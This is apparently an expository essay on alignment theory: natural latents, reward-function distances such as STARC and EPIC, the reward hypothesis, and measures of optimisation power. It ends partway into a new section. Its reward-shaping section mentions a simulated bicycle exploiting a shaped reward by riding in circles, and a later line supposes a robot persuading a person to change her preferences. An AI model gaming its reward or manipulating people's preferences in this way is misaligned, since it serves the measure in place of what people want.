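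People could have the same trouble with an AI system. An instruction to protect trees is useful only if something inside the system corresponds to trees. Physics gives some reason to hope that something will. After a long time, the best way to predict the speed of one particle in a gas, short of simulating every particle, is to use the gas's energy. Even a far more intelligent being would therefore need the concept of energy, or something equivalent, unless it could run that simulation. It is an open question whether predicting the world requires a concept of trees in the same way.

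### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth, who proposed the True Name test, and David Lorell ask when Anna can be sure that her concept has a counterpart in Bob's model, whatever that model is. They assume that Anna and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations by a latent variable, a quantity that neither observes directly.

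Suppose the observations are two cards. A fair coin decides whether both are red or both are black, and each card then gets its own random number from 1 to 10. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions that a latent can meet:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, the observations are independent. If we know that the cards are red, the first card tells us nothing more about the second.
- Redundancy: each observation alone determines the latent. Either card shows the colour.

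A latent that meets both is a natural latent. Each condition is easy to meet without the other:

| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The colour | yes | yes |
| Everything on the first card | yes | no, because the second card doesn't show the first number |
| A constant, which says nothing | no | yes |

### Why the mediator determines the redundant latent

The main theorem is that any mediating latent M determines any redundant latent R. Because R is redundant, there are rules f and g such that R = f(X₁) = g(X₂). Given any value of M, the observations are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too, yet they are always equal. Suppose each equals some value r with probability p. The probability that both equal r is p because they always agree, and p² because they are independent. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. R therefore has only one possible value once we know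 M.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. By the theorem, every other mediator determines it, so it is the mediator with the least information. It also determines every other redundant latent, so it is the redundant latent with the most information. Two natural latents over the same observations must therefore determine each other, and can differ only by a relabelling, such as writing 0 and 1 for red and black. An earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, calls such a latent unique up to isomorphism.

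This guarantees that if Anna's concept is the colour, she can recover it from any latent of Bob's that explains the connection between the cards. Bob can't always recover his latent from the colour. For example, if his latent is everything on the first card, it includes the card's number, which has no counterpart in Anna's concept.

The conditions are also necessary. Bob is free to use the whole first card as his latent, since the two cards are independent once we know the first. If Anna wants a guarantee that covers this choice, the first card must determine her latent. Bob could equally use the second card, so that must determine it as well. These two requirements together are redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore don't have to assume redundancy, because it follows from the task, given that both latents mediate. Few of the axioms in earlier sections have as good a justification.

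They also suggest why minds might settle on natural latents even if they aren't trying to translate anything. A system with limited capacity that predicts some observations from others has a reason to keep the smallest mediator. A system that must cope with losing an input has a reason to track the information that every input contains.

### When the cards disagree

Exact redundancy is very fragile. Suppose the printer sometimes ignores the coin and picks the second card's colour at random. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) calculates what happens:

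| Chance that the second colour is random | Largest exactly redundant latent | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0 bits | 0.955 bits |
| 10% | 0 bits | 0.714 bits |

Once every pair of colours is possible, Anna and Bob can't each name a shared quantity with certainty. When Anna sees a red first card, Bob's second card could be red or black, so he must write down the same thing for both colours to be sure of matching her. The same goes for Anna, so they both write the same thing whatever colours they see.

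Information theorists studied this problem long before alignment researchers did. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner measured the information that two people can both extract with certainty, each from their own observation. In 1975 Aaron Wyner measured the information in the simplest latent that fully explains a correlation. If the second colour differs from the first 10% of the time, the Gács–Körner measure is 0 bits, mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.873 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three measures are equal.

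A useful theory therefore has to tolerate errors. Wentworth and Lorell define the mediation error as the information the observations share given the latent, and the redundancy error as the entropy of the latent given one observation. With a 1% chance of a random colour, the first card's colour has no mediation error, but it has a redundancy error of 0.045 bits when we observe only the second card. A weaker form of the main theorem still holds. The entropy of a redundant latent given a mediator is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

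Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes the majority, heads or tails, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly, because the tosses are independent once we know it. The majority is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority as the first. The two majorities are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. They compute a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

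No single latent in the example is both a good mediator and a good redundant latent. The majority is a poor mediator because if the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and "mostly heads" doesn't explain that. The bias is a poor redundant latent because 1,000 tosses leave it uncertain.

### How often does a natural latent exist?

This conflict is common with continuous quantities. Suppose two good thermometers hang in the same room. If we round the true temperature to whole degrees, either thermometer almost always gives the right degree. But the readings also agree about the tenths, and the rounded temperature doesn't explain why. If we round to thousandths instead, the rounded temperature explains nearly all the agreement, but neither reading determines it.

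*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) works out how good a compromise can be. It uses a more lenient redundancy error, which counts only what the second observation adds about the latent after we have seen the first. For any latent, with any distribution,

sum of the two redundancy errors = information in the latent about both observations − mutual information of the observations + mediation error.

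A latent therefore incurs error if it carries more information than the observations share, or if it leaves some of what they share unexplained. For the colours that differ 10% of the time, Wyner's simplest mediator carries 0.873 bits and the colours share 0.531 bits, so its two redundancy errors add up to the difference, 0.342 bits.

For two measurements with a joint normal distribution, the post derives the full trade-off between the shared information a latent leaves unexplained and its redundancy errors. If the correlation is 0.8, the measurements share 0.74 bits. A latent that explains all of this has a redundancy error of at least 0.42 bits for each measurement. If it leaves 0.05 bits unexplained, that minimum falls to 0.26 bits. If all the errors are equal, the smallest they can be is about 0.16 bits. Better instruments don't help, because this value rises slightly, to about 0.21 bits,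 as the correlation approaches 1. The error disappears only if the measurements are identical.

This affects some of the paper's examples. Wentworth and Lorell count the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500. But the second batch doubles the data, which halves the variance of our estimate of the bias and so gives us another half a bit of information about it. This is true however long the batches are, so the error doesn't go to zero. Half a bit may still be a small share of what we learn about the bias from a long batch.

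Concepts with a few distinct values and many traces do much better. Suppose each card carries its colour in 101 spots, and the printer gets each spot wrong 10% of the time, independently. The majority of spots on either card then almost always gives the true colour, and the colour fully explains the connection between the cards. The colour of a bicycle, Wentworth and Lorell's example of redundancy, is like this because almost any patch of a photograph of the frame shows it. Many concepts that matter in alignment, such as consent, leave fewer traces.

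### What the two minds must already agree on

The theorem assumes that Anna and Bob divide the world into observations in the same way. If the first observation is both cards' colours and the second is both cards' numbers, the two are independent, so there is no connection to explain and the natural latent is a constant. The facts are the same as before, but the colour is no longer a natural latent. Choosing the division is like choosing a game in Shapley explanations, where a unique answer also depended on a choice that the theorem doesn't determine.

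For concepts like "window", this choice can lead to circularity. If we identify the concept by comparing windows and asking what they all reveal, we must already know which things are windows. Wentworth and Lorell admit that people still have to do "the hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents".

The framework does address a limitation of an earlier theorem of Wentworth's, which applied only to an infinite collection of variables. That theorem's conclusion could fail for large finite collections, and real collections, such as the world's windows, are finite. The new framework needs only two observations. It also handles approximation, which an earlier *Natural Latents* post presenting the new mathematics described as a major piece that had been missing.

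Approximation in the predictions themselves still causes trouble. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a line that carries a million bits. Anna is almost certain that the line works, so that the output equals the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵. Their predictions are then about 50 bits apart, meaning that it takes about 50 bits of evidence to turn one view into the other. That seems tiny beside observations of two million bits.

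Anna and Bob each have an almost perfect natural latent, with errors of around a billionth of a bit. Anna's is the message, which contains a million bits, and Bob's is a constant, which contains none. We can make the errors as small as we like and the difference between the latents exponentially larger than the distance between the predictions, so there can be no theorem that nearby predictions always give similar natural latents.

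The example is less alarming than it sounds. It seems right that Anna has a concept of the message and Bob doesn't, because he thinks there is no message. They would agree as soon as they saw one transmission, since a million matching bits are far more than the 50 needed to change Bob's mind. The post offers a partial repair. If we build each latent by a particular random procedure, the latents still differ by about a million bits, but Anna and Bob agree to within about 100 bits about what each value implies for the observations. There is a more general bound, but it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

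The gap in the guarantee remains. In the comments on the *Natural Latents* post that announced the 2025 paper, one of its authors acknowledged that the guarantee lacks robustness when the two minds only approximately agree on predictions. It helps that Anna and Bob need to agree only about the two observations in question, but an AI system and a person will rarely have exactly the same probabilities for anything complicated.

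### A proof withdrawn and replaced

A separate conjecture concerned the lenient version of redundancy, under which the second observation adds nothing about the latent once we know the first. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent stochastic if it meets this condition, and deterministic if one observation removes all doubt about it. For example, the colour of the cards together with the result of an unrelated coin toss is a stochastic natural latent. We learn the colour from the first card and nothing about the toss from either card, so the second card adds nothing. The latent isn't deterministic, because the result of the toss remains unknown.

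The difference matters because the uniqueness result needs deterministic latents. If Anna's latent includes one private toss and Bob's includes another, neither can calculate the other's latent. Stochastic latents, however, are easier to find in data. One can look for three variables where each mediates between the other two.

In the exact case, dropping the noise easily turns a stochastic natural latent into a deterministic one. It is harder to determine whether this still works with small errors. A comment on *$500 Bounty Problem*, which offered a prize for the answer in April 2025, gives an example with labelled coins. A label giving a coin's exact bias is an approximate stochastic natural latent for two sets of 200 tosses. The label's first binary digit, which indicates roughly whether heads or tails is more likely, is close to deterministic.

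In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The proof began by replacing the latent with a fresh random draw that depended only on the second observation. It relied on a result they had published a day earlier in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which claimed that this replacement increases the error at most ninefold.

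Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood discovered that that result is false. Its argument replaced the usual measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a simpler geometric one, because the two are nearly equal when the divergence is small. But they can differ for rare events, even when the divergence is small. If one distribution gives an event a probability of one in a thousand and the other gives it one in a billion, the divergence is about 0.018 bits and the geometric estimate is about 0.003. As the smaller probability approaches zero, the ratio of the divergence to the estimate grows without limit.

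Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair the step. The *Natural Latents* post had said that the proof let them write their paper about deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality", and they added a note that the proof had "a fatal flaw". The paper's theorems still hold because they are about deterministic latents, but the flaw undermines the claim that they also cover the stochastic case.

Gillen and Harwood then tried to rescue the conjecture. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* showed that any latent that is a function of the two observations has redundancy errors no larger than the entropy left in each observation when the other is known. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026) noted that a constant, a copy of the first observation and a copy of the second are always available as deterministic latents. For colours that differ 10% of the time,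 the constant has a total error of 0.531 bits and each copy has 0.469. Some deterministic latent therefore always has a limited error, but the conjecture requires one with a small error whenever a stochastic latent's error is small.

On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof that, for any two observations with finitely many possible values, some deterministic function of them has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. The total error is the mediation error plus one redundancy error for each observation. The factor of 1,771 holds for every distribution.

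Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. He didn't publish a version in ordinary prose, and the argument is apparently very ugly. Someone else had independently written the conjecture in Lean, and confirmed that the proof also establishes that version. Others have since reduced C to 96 and extended the result to more than two observations, with a constant that depends on the number of observations. Numerical searches suggest that the smallest possible C for two observations is around 2, and it can't be below 1.948.

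The theorem's practical value depends on the size of C. If two observations share one bit, a constant latent already has a total error of one bit, so the theorem is informative only if the stochastic latent's errors add up to less than 1/C bits. That limit is about 0.0006 bits for C = 1,771 and about 0.01 bits for C = 96, and most real data will be noisier than that. If C were 2, the limit would be half a bit.

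The theorem also limits only the sum of the errors, and a stronger version that limits each error separately is false. For example, with the colours that differ 10% of the time, a latent could reveal the first colour with probability 1% and otherwise reveal nothing. This latent leaves 0.526 of the 0.531 shared bits unexplained, and its redundancy error is only 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent that explains at least as much has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times as large. The example doesn't contradict the theorem because the unexplained part makes up most of both sums.

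The proof doesn't show how to construct the deterministic latent. Someone who finds a good enough stochastic natural latent in a data set knows that a deterministic one exists, but still has to look for it.

### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell offer several observations as evidence that different minds converge on the same concepts. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings before hearing it. Researchers have found interpretable structure inside neural networks, including what look like representations of human concepts. People can merge different networks into one that works. Wentworth and Lorell also cite Huh and colleagues' 2024 paper on the "platonic representation hypothesis" as suggesting that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

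These observations could have explanations other than natural latents. Babies have the same kind of nervous system and the same evolutionary history as the adults who teach them. Networks that learn from human writing may acquire human concepts because the writers had them. Wentworth and Lorell's merging example concerns fine-tuned language models, which are existing models that have been trained further. Models fine-tuned from the same parent can inherit shared representations. Convergence between networks with different designs, trained on different kinds of data, would be much better evidence, and convergence on exactly the features that are natural latents would be better still. Wentworth and Lorell report no experiment of that kind.

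The theory makes testable predictions. The post on exact prices argues that when two observers can see several features of an object, the best shared concept keeps the features where their views overlap strongly and discards the others. Overlap usually weakens with distance, so the concept should lose features one at a time as the observers move apart, rather than blurring gradually. The post suggests looking for this pattern in the representations that neural networks learn.

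## Is there a uniqueness theorem for comparing reward functions?

An AI system that shares our concept of a tree still needs a measure of how much a tree is worth compared with, say, a shorter road. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, designers express this with a reward function, which assigns a number to every step based on the agent's current state, the action it takes and the state it reaches. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. If the discount factor is 0.9, a reward that comes one step later counts 0.9 times as much.

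It is hard to write a reward function for a complicated task without rewarding something unwanted, so researchers often have a program learn one from data, such as people's choices between examples of behaviour. They then need to know how far the learned reward is from the intended one.

Subtracting a learned reward function from the intended one doesn't show whether they lead to the same choices. Suppose a robot fetches Anna one drink, and the intended rewards are 5 for tea, 4 for coffee and 0 for water. Learned rewards of 60, 50 and 10 are far from these numbers but lead to the same choices. Learned rewards of 4, 5 and 0 are close to them but make the robot bring coffee instead of tea. Checking the learned reward on a sample of cases isn't enough either, because an agent that optimises it may end up in cases unlike the sample.

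### Added rewards that change nothing

We can change the zero and unit of Anna's rewards, like those of utilities, without affecting any choice. In tasks with several steps, many other changes to the rewards also leave choices unaffected, but some do not. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every step and earns 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, someone adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the two together earn 1, and without a discount the bicycle does best to repeat them forever. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm reported a similar failure, in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

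The remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the bicycle now also loses 3 when it turns back.

Suppose an agent takes two steps through states with potentials 2, 5 and 0, and the discount is 0.9. The first step adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The second adds 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which is discounted to −4.5 because it comes one step later. The total is −2. If the middle state had potential 10 instead, the additions would be 7 and −10. The second would be discounted to −9, so the total would again be −2. The total is always minus the potential of the starting state, provided the final state has potential 0. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

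Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such additions leave the best policies unchanged whatever the environment's dynamics, and that no others do so in general. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the undiscounted case, where the additions must sum to zero around every loop. If they do, any two routes between the same states gain the same amount, and we can recover the potentials by adding up the gains along any route. If instead one route gains 3 and another gains 2, the additions will reverse the agent's choice in a task where the second route was better by half a point.

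The words "in general" apply to the original reward as well as the environment, because particular pairs of rewards can be equivalent in other ways. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for taking a certain action in a certain state if the agent stays put, 0.1 if it moves on, and 0 for everything else. Swapping the 1 and the 0.1 isn't a change of potentials or of unit, but both versions rank all policies identically in every environment, because they only reward taking that action early and often.

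### What choices reveal about a reward

Since different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, we may not be able to identify a reward by observing behaviour. If Anna always picks tea when all three drinks are available, we can't tell whether her rewards for tea, coffee and water are 5, 4 and 0 or 5, 0 and 4, however long we watch. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a reward partially identifiable. They group together all the rewards that would produce the same data, and ask whether all the rewards in a group give the same result in the intended use. In this example, the ambiguity is harmless while tea is available, but when it runs out, we don't know whether Anna would prefer coffee or water.

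If Anna sometimes makes mistakes, we can learn more. A common assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that she picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β measures how reliable she is. If she picks coffee 20 times as often as water, coffee's reward must be higher by log 20/β, or about 3/β. In a single choice, how often she picks each option then determines her rewards up to their zero point and unit, even if we don't know β. But this depends on the assumption about her mistakes. If she sometimes takes water only because it's nearer, we will overestimate how much she likes it.

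### Removing the differences that don't matter

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances that remove irrelevant differences between reward functions before comparing them. It assumes a fixed environment, which makes more differences irrelevant. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 4 in one and 0 in the other is equivalent to a reward of 2 in both. Rewards for impossible steps don't matter either. Two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only in these ways, in potentials and in unit.

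A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and let V(s) be the total reward it expects from state s. Replace the reward for each step with the average of R + γV(s′) − V(s) over the states s′ it could lead to. Adding potentials lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the potentials cancel.
2. Divide the result by a measure of its size, such as the gap between the best and the worst policy.
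3. Measure the distance between the two results in any standard way.

For Anna's drinks, the random policy's expected reward is 3, so the first step subtracts 3 from 5, 4 and 0 to get 2, 1 and −3. Dividing by 5, the gap between the best and worst drink, gives 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6. The rewards 60, 50 and 10 give the same three numbers, so their distance from the intended rewards is 0.

A good distance should measure how much we could lose by relying on the learned reward. If we replace one policy with another that scores at least as high on the learned reward, the regret is the intended reward we lose, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Suppose the learned rewards are 4 for tea, 5 for coffee and 0 for water, and we replace tea with an 80% chance of coffee and a 20% chance of water. The learned reward stays at 4, but the intended reward falls from 5 to 3.2. That is a loss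 of 1.8 out of 5, or 36%, the largest possible in this example.

| Learned reward for tea, coffee, water | Distance without the first two steps | STARC, square root of summed squares | STARC, summed absolute differences | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 50, 10 | 72.4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4, 5, 0 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 36% |
| 100, 47, 0 | 104.3 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 33% |
| 0, 1, 5 | 7.7 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 100% |

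Skalse and colleagues prove that for every STARC distance d there are positive constants L and U such that

L × d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × d

for all pairs of rewards. The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees a small regret. The lower bound means that a large distance is never a false alarm.

They also prove that any two distances with both kinds of bound agree up to constant factors. If d has the lower bound with constant L and d′ has the upper bound with constant U′, then L × d is at most U′ × d′, so d is at most U′/L times d′. Swapping d and d′ gives the bound in the other direction. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, all of them reachable, and one fixed environment. The constants can differ between environments.

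### What the uniqueness theorem adds

The uniqueness result nearly restates its conditions. A distance that satisfies both bounds equals worst-case regret up to constant factors, so two such distances can hardly differ by more than constant factors. The harder and more useful result is that such a distance exists and that we can calculate it.

Two distances that agree up to constant factors can still rank rewards differently. In the table, one STARC distance puts 100, 47 and 0 closer to the intended reward than 4, 5 and 0, and the other puts it further away. Skalse and colleagues measured how well many distances correlated with regret on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The STARC distances had correlations between 0.71 and 0.87, depending on the choices in the second and third steps. They call the theory "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between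 rewards, which seems too strong when the remaining choice matters this much.

It does improve on earlier proposals. The first was EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which removes potentials and uses the correlation between the two rewards. EPIC needs no knowledge of the environment, which is also its weakness. Suppose two rewards both give 1,000 for walking through a wall and are otherwise opposites. EPIC rates them as very close, although an agent that maximises one does as badly as possible on the other. EPIC also gives a positive distance between the rewards with 1 and 0.1 swapped, which are equivalent in every environment.

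*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for evaluating learned rewards on steps unlike their training data, and proposes DARD, a distance that takes the environment into account. Skalse and colleagues show that steps that are impossible in the environment can still affect DARD. In their experiment, the original versions of EPIC and DARD both correlated with regret at about 0.78, compared with 0.86 for the STARC distance that used the same measure of size and distance.

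In large environments, people have to estimate STARC distances from samples, and the estimates can be poor. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and an equivalent one with added potentials was 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimated distance to the opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates were in the expected order, but someone who saw only the 0.90 could not have concluded that the learned reward was safe to use.

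The choice of regret as the standard matters more than any of this. With rewards of 100, 47 and 0, a robot that maximises the learned reward brings tea, which is exactly what Anna wants. The 33% regret arises only if the robot moves from coffee to a 47% chance of tea and a 53% chance of water. Someone who is sure the robot will find the best policy can ignore that case. But training often stops short of the best policy, so it's reasonable to ask that every improvement on the learned reward be safe. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

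Later work does not agree on one standard. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes a distance for data that cover few of the possible steps, and bounds the regret of optimal policies. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses several measures of difference, some of which aren't distances in the mathematical sense. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists measures from weak to strong. The weakest compares only the best actions, so it would give 100, 47 and 0 a perfect score.

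These comparisons all require the intended reward, and if we could write that down, we wouldn't need to learn it. Researchers can therefore use STARC to prove guarantees or to test learning methods on tasks where they know the reward, but they can't use it to check a reward learned from Anna against what she wants.

### Which goals have a reward function?

There may also be no reward function that expresses what Anna wants. Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what this requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions.

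If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility, and we can define the reward for a step as the change in utility. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For it to depend only on the latest observation and action, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

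Suppose Bob prefers soup to cake, but after a bowl of soup he prefers cake to more soup. Putting soup first reverses his preference, so the factor would have to be negative, and no reward of this kind fits. We could include in each observation whether he has already had soup, but the axioms would then cover histories that can't happen, such as one in which he has his first bowl twice. Savage's theorem had the same difficulty with impossible acts.

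Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when such a reward and discount exist. The reward is then unique up to a positive scale factor. Potentials can no longer be chosen freely, because these preferences compare histories of every length and so determine what a single step is worth, whereas a ranking of policies determines only differences between long-run totals.

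*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that some tasks have no reward of this kind. For example, suppose we want a robot to turn the same way at two junctions, whichever way that is. If its reward depends only on the junction and the turn, the total rewards for left-left and right-right add up to the same amount as those for left-right and right-left. So the two matching routes can't both score higher than both mixed ones.

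Other researchers have changed the axioms. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to a single fixed discount. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a theory of lexicographic rewards, where one quantity always takes priority over another. For example, if no gain in speed can justify any added risk of injury, the break-even lottery that continuity requires does not exist.

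*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment and not to the agent's own random choices. Many training methods give agents a bonus for acting unpredictably. Such a bonus violates the full independence axiom, but it follows from the axioms when independence is restricted in this way. As with Rényi's and Tsallis's entropies, a small change to one axiom leads to a different formula.

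All these theorems take the preferences as given. Someone still has to find out that Anna likes tea slightly more than coffee, and the numbers 5, 4 and 0 would satisfy the axioms equally well if they represented Bob's preferences, or if the robot had persuaded Anna to like tea.

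## Is there a uniqueness theorem for the amount of optimisation?

A reward function specifies a system's goal but not how strongly the system optimises for it. This strength matters because, by Goodhart's law, a flawed measure does the most harm under strong optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) asks whether anyone can do for optimisation what Shannon did for information.

### Bits of improbability

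The starting point was Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks the possible outcomes by preference and considers the probability that, without any optimisation, the outcome would have been at least as good as the actual one. The score is minus the base-two logarithm of that probability. If a room left alone would be tidy with probability 1/2,048, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. A score of 20 bits means that it would take about a million random attempts to do as well.

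The number depends heavily on the default, the probability distribution over what would have happened anyway, much as a Shapley explanation depends on the choice of game. If a cleaner comes to the room on half of all days, the same robot doing the same work scores 1 bit. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that nobody has defined the random tries. The default is even harder to define when people are involved. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you expect to arrive. If your own beliefs are the default, the arrival is unsurprising and your friend gets almost no credit. The default has to leave out the friend's skill and keep everything else, and nobody has a general rule for doing that.

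Yudkowsky's score also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of 1/3. One action guarantees the middle outcome. The default would do at least that well two times in three, so the action scores 0.585 bits. Another action gives an even chance of the worst and best outcomes, which score 0 and 1.585 bits. It averages 0.792 bits, although its expected utility is only 2, compared with 3 for the first action. Doing nothing averages 0.723 bits, which is also more than the first action scores.

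### Putting utility into the score

The obvious repair is to include the utilities, but their zero and unit are arbitrary, so the score must not depend on them. Several attempts failed on this or a related point:

- Altair, whose comparison of agent theory with Turing's work came up earlier, proposed in 2012 to divide the gain in expected utility by its starting level. Going from 7/3 to 3 is then a gain of 0.29. If we add 10 to every utility, which changes no preference, the gain shrinks to 0.05.
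- Wentworth turns utilities into probabilities proportional to 2 to the power of the utility. For 0, 3 and 4 these are 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, which correspond to 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The differences are 3 and 1, exactly the differences in utility, so a "bit" here is just a unit of utility.
- The 2023 team measured every utility from the worst outcome and asked what share of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The best outcome then scores 0.807 bits. But if we add a disaster with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero, it scores 1.582.

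The team said the last problem was that an impossible disaster can make scores arbitrarily low. Under their formula, such a disaster instead moves scores back towards Yudkowsky's, which ignore the sizes of the utilities, but it is still a problem that an impossible event changes the score.

Yudkowsky had sketched another version, which asks how rare it is for a plan to have an expected utility at least as high as the one being scored. If our two actions and doing nothing are the only plans and are equally likely, the guaranteed middle outcome scores 1.585 bits and the gamble scores 0. That is the right order, but adding a hundred useless plans raises the guaranteed outcome's score to 6.69 bits.

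### Six conditions and a familiar answer

In August 2023 the team followed Shannon more closely and listed conditions for a score that depends on the default, the result of the action and the utilities:

- Continuity: a small change in any of these changes the score only a little.
- Scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Translation: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
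- Zero: an action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- Convex-linearity: if chance decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by probability.

A seventh, informal condition was that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". A measure is weird if an impossible disaster can distort it, and interesting if it leads to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly.

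The first six conditions hold exactly when

score = α × (expected utility after the action − expected utility by default),

where α is a positive factor that can depend on the default and the utilities.

The argument starts from convex-linearity, which makes the score of any action the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. The outcome scores therefore behave like a utility function, and by strict monotonicity they rank all gambles as the original utilities do. Since utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation, the outcome scores must be α times the original utilities plus a constant. The zero condition fixes the constant by requiring the default to score zero. The scaling and translation conditions then only require α to adjust when we change the units.

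The team counted this as a failure. They wanted a quantity that relates to utility as information relates to probability, but from the conditions they got only expected utility with a new zero and unit.

Their theorem doesn't prove that the seventh condition can't be met, because α can vary with the situation. One reader of the earlier post suggested counting standard deviations of utility under the default, which amounts to one choice of α. In our example the standard deviation is 1.70, so the guaranteed middle outcome scores 0.39 and the gamble −0.20. Impossible disasters don't affect these scores. But the result is still expected utility, measured in a unit that varies from case to case. The team considered the theorem moderately strong evidence that no measure meeting the first six conditions is interesting, which seems about right.

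The theorem is also less surprising than Shannon's, because two of these six conditions already involve expected utility, whereas his chain rule doesn't involve logarithms. A commenter on the August post questioned exactly those two conditions. Suppose you want money, and a menial job pays more than robbing someone and getting away with it. Strict monotonicity gives the job the higher score, although the robbery is much harder to pull off. One reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. The two disagree about whether "optimisation" refers to difficulty or to benefit, and a theorem that starts from expected utility can't settle that.

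### The least disturbance

Garrabrant proposed a measure that gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five formal conditions. The disturbance an action causes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the default distribution from the new one, which measures how far the action moves the probabilities. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility.

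In our example, the smallest disturbance that gives an expected utility of 3 changes the three probabilities from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This takes 0.138 bits, so guaranteeing the middle outcome scores 0.138, and any disturbance beyond that does not raise the score. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would restore the original expected utility.

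| Action | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's score | Standard deviations | Garrabrant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.33 | 0.723 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.585 | 0.39 | 0.138 |
| Even chance of worst and best | 2 | 0.792 | −0.20 | −0.020 |
| Best outcome for certain | 4 | 1.585 | 0.98 | infinite |

Suppose the default gives success a probability of 1/2. Raising it to 3/4 scores 0.208 bits. If we toss a coin to decide whether to do this or nothing, the probability is 5/8. Convex-linearity would require a score of 0.104, half of 0.208, but the score is 0.047. Garrabrant's measure therefore can't be an average of scores assigned to success and failure. It resembles entropy but has no counterpart to the information in a single outcome, so the analogy with information theory is incomplete.

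The score in the last row is infinite because the divergence, measured in this direction, is infinite whenever an action rules out something that the default allowed. If we measure it in the opposite direction, the best outcome scores 1.585 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's measure. The team noted that other notions of disturbance would also work, so the proposal still requires choosing one.

### Orderings instead of utilities

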